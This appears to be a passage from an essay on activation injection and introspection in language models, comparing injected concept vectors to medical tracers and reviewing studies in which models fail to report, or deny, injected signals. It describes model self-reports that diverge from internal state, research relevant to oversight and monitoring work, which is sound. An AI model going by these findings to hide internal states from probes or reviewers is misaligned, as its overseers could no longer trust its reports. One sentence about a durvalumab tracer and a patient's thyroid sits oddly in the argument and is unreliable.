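The comparison with tracers depends less on whether this is introspection than on whether the network reacts to the injection. Suppose Singh and colleagues are right, and a model detects only that its state is unusual. An injected bread vector would then carry the concept of bread to later layers and also trigger whatever the network does when its state is unusual. An ordinary mention of bread has only the first effect, but a researcher who injects the vector to study how the network handles bread would measure both.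 The durvalumab tracer may have caused a similar problem in the patient whose thyroid became inflamed.

A control experiment by Zou and colleagues comes close to testing this. They wrote the concept words into the text at the marked positions and injected nothing. The models rarely identified the written word's position as altered, although they often identified the injected vector's position. The network therefore treated the injected concept differently from the written one, whereas de Hevesy and Paneth could find no chemical difference between radium D and lead. The comparison isn't exact, because the vector was added to another token's activation, while a written word replaces the token.

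If odd prompts also trigger the reaction, then ordinary text can activate the same pathway, so the pathway isn't hidden and the divergence may be harmless in other respects. But the injected signal still fails the first two conditions for a tracer, because it doesn't behave like the natural signal and its dose is large enough to change what the network does.

The reaction may be small enough for some purposes. Opus 4.1 answered unrelated yes-or-no questions normally at the strength that produced the most reports, so a detectable injection doesn't disturb everything the model does. A researcher could also use a smaller dose, but the network probably begins to react at doses well below those that produce a report. In Gemma, the evidence carriers became steadily more active as the dose rose, and the model's answer changed only after the carriers had suppressed the gates enough.

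### Injections that models don't report

Lowering the strength until the model stops reporting the injection would identify a safe dose only if every harmful injection produced a report.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting models with vectors for pain. The injections changed the models' behaviour, and a probe could still detect the vectors at the point where the answer forms. The models could also learn to name the vectors without error, but without that training they rarely reported pain more often than in matched control trials, even when the researchers asked during the injection. The largest excess over the control trials was 2.2 percentage points.

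Lindsey found another kind of unreported effect. If researchers insert the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it makes no sense, the model later says the word was an accident. If they also inject a bread vector into the activations before that word, the model accepts the word as its own choice. The injection changed the model's account of its intention, but the model did not identify the injection as the reason.

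Sometimes a model has information about the injection but still answers "No". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) converted the residual stream of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model into logits at each layer. The middle layers showed clear signs of detection, but these faded in the last layers, and the model denied the injection. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

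Training a model to refuse requests also suppresses its reports of injected signals. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that produces refusals in Gemma, detection at the same injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false reports rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Most of the injections the original model did not report were therefore detectable.

A probe can also find a disturbance long before the model can report it. In Rubin and colleagues' test with nine sentences, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 percent of the time early in OLMo's training, when the model's own answers were still at chance. The same probe scored 37.2 percent on a network with random weights. The transformer architecture spreads the disturbance to other tokens whether or not the model has learned to use it.

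Models trained to detect injections still miss some of them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested their Gemma model on steering vectors of equal length, calculated differently from those in its training. The model detected 64 to 96 percent of the vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors, but at most 9 percent of those that didn't. It also rejected 94 percent of random vectors. When such a model reports no injection, it may therefore have missed one unlike those it was trained on.

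Results for newer Claude models suggest why so many injected signals go unreported. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after Lindsey's experiments. For each token in the vocabulary, they used gradients averaged over 1,000 prompts to find the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token, now or later. They then split each concept vector into the best approximation they could build from 16 of these directions and the remainder.

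The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance, or squared length. Injecting it alone made Sonnet 4.5 report the concept almost as often as injecting the direction for the concept's own word. The rest of the vector produced few reports, even when injected at several times the strength.

The rest of the injected vector may still affect other parts of the computation. The same researchers found that the model can write fluently and understand its input when they suppress the directions it can put into words, so much of its ordinary processing must use other directions. Setting a safe dose by asking Sonnet 4.5 what it noticed would mostly test about a fifteenth of the injected vector's variance.
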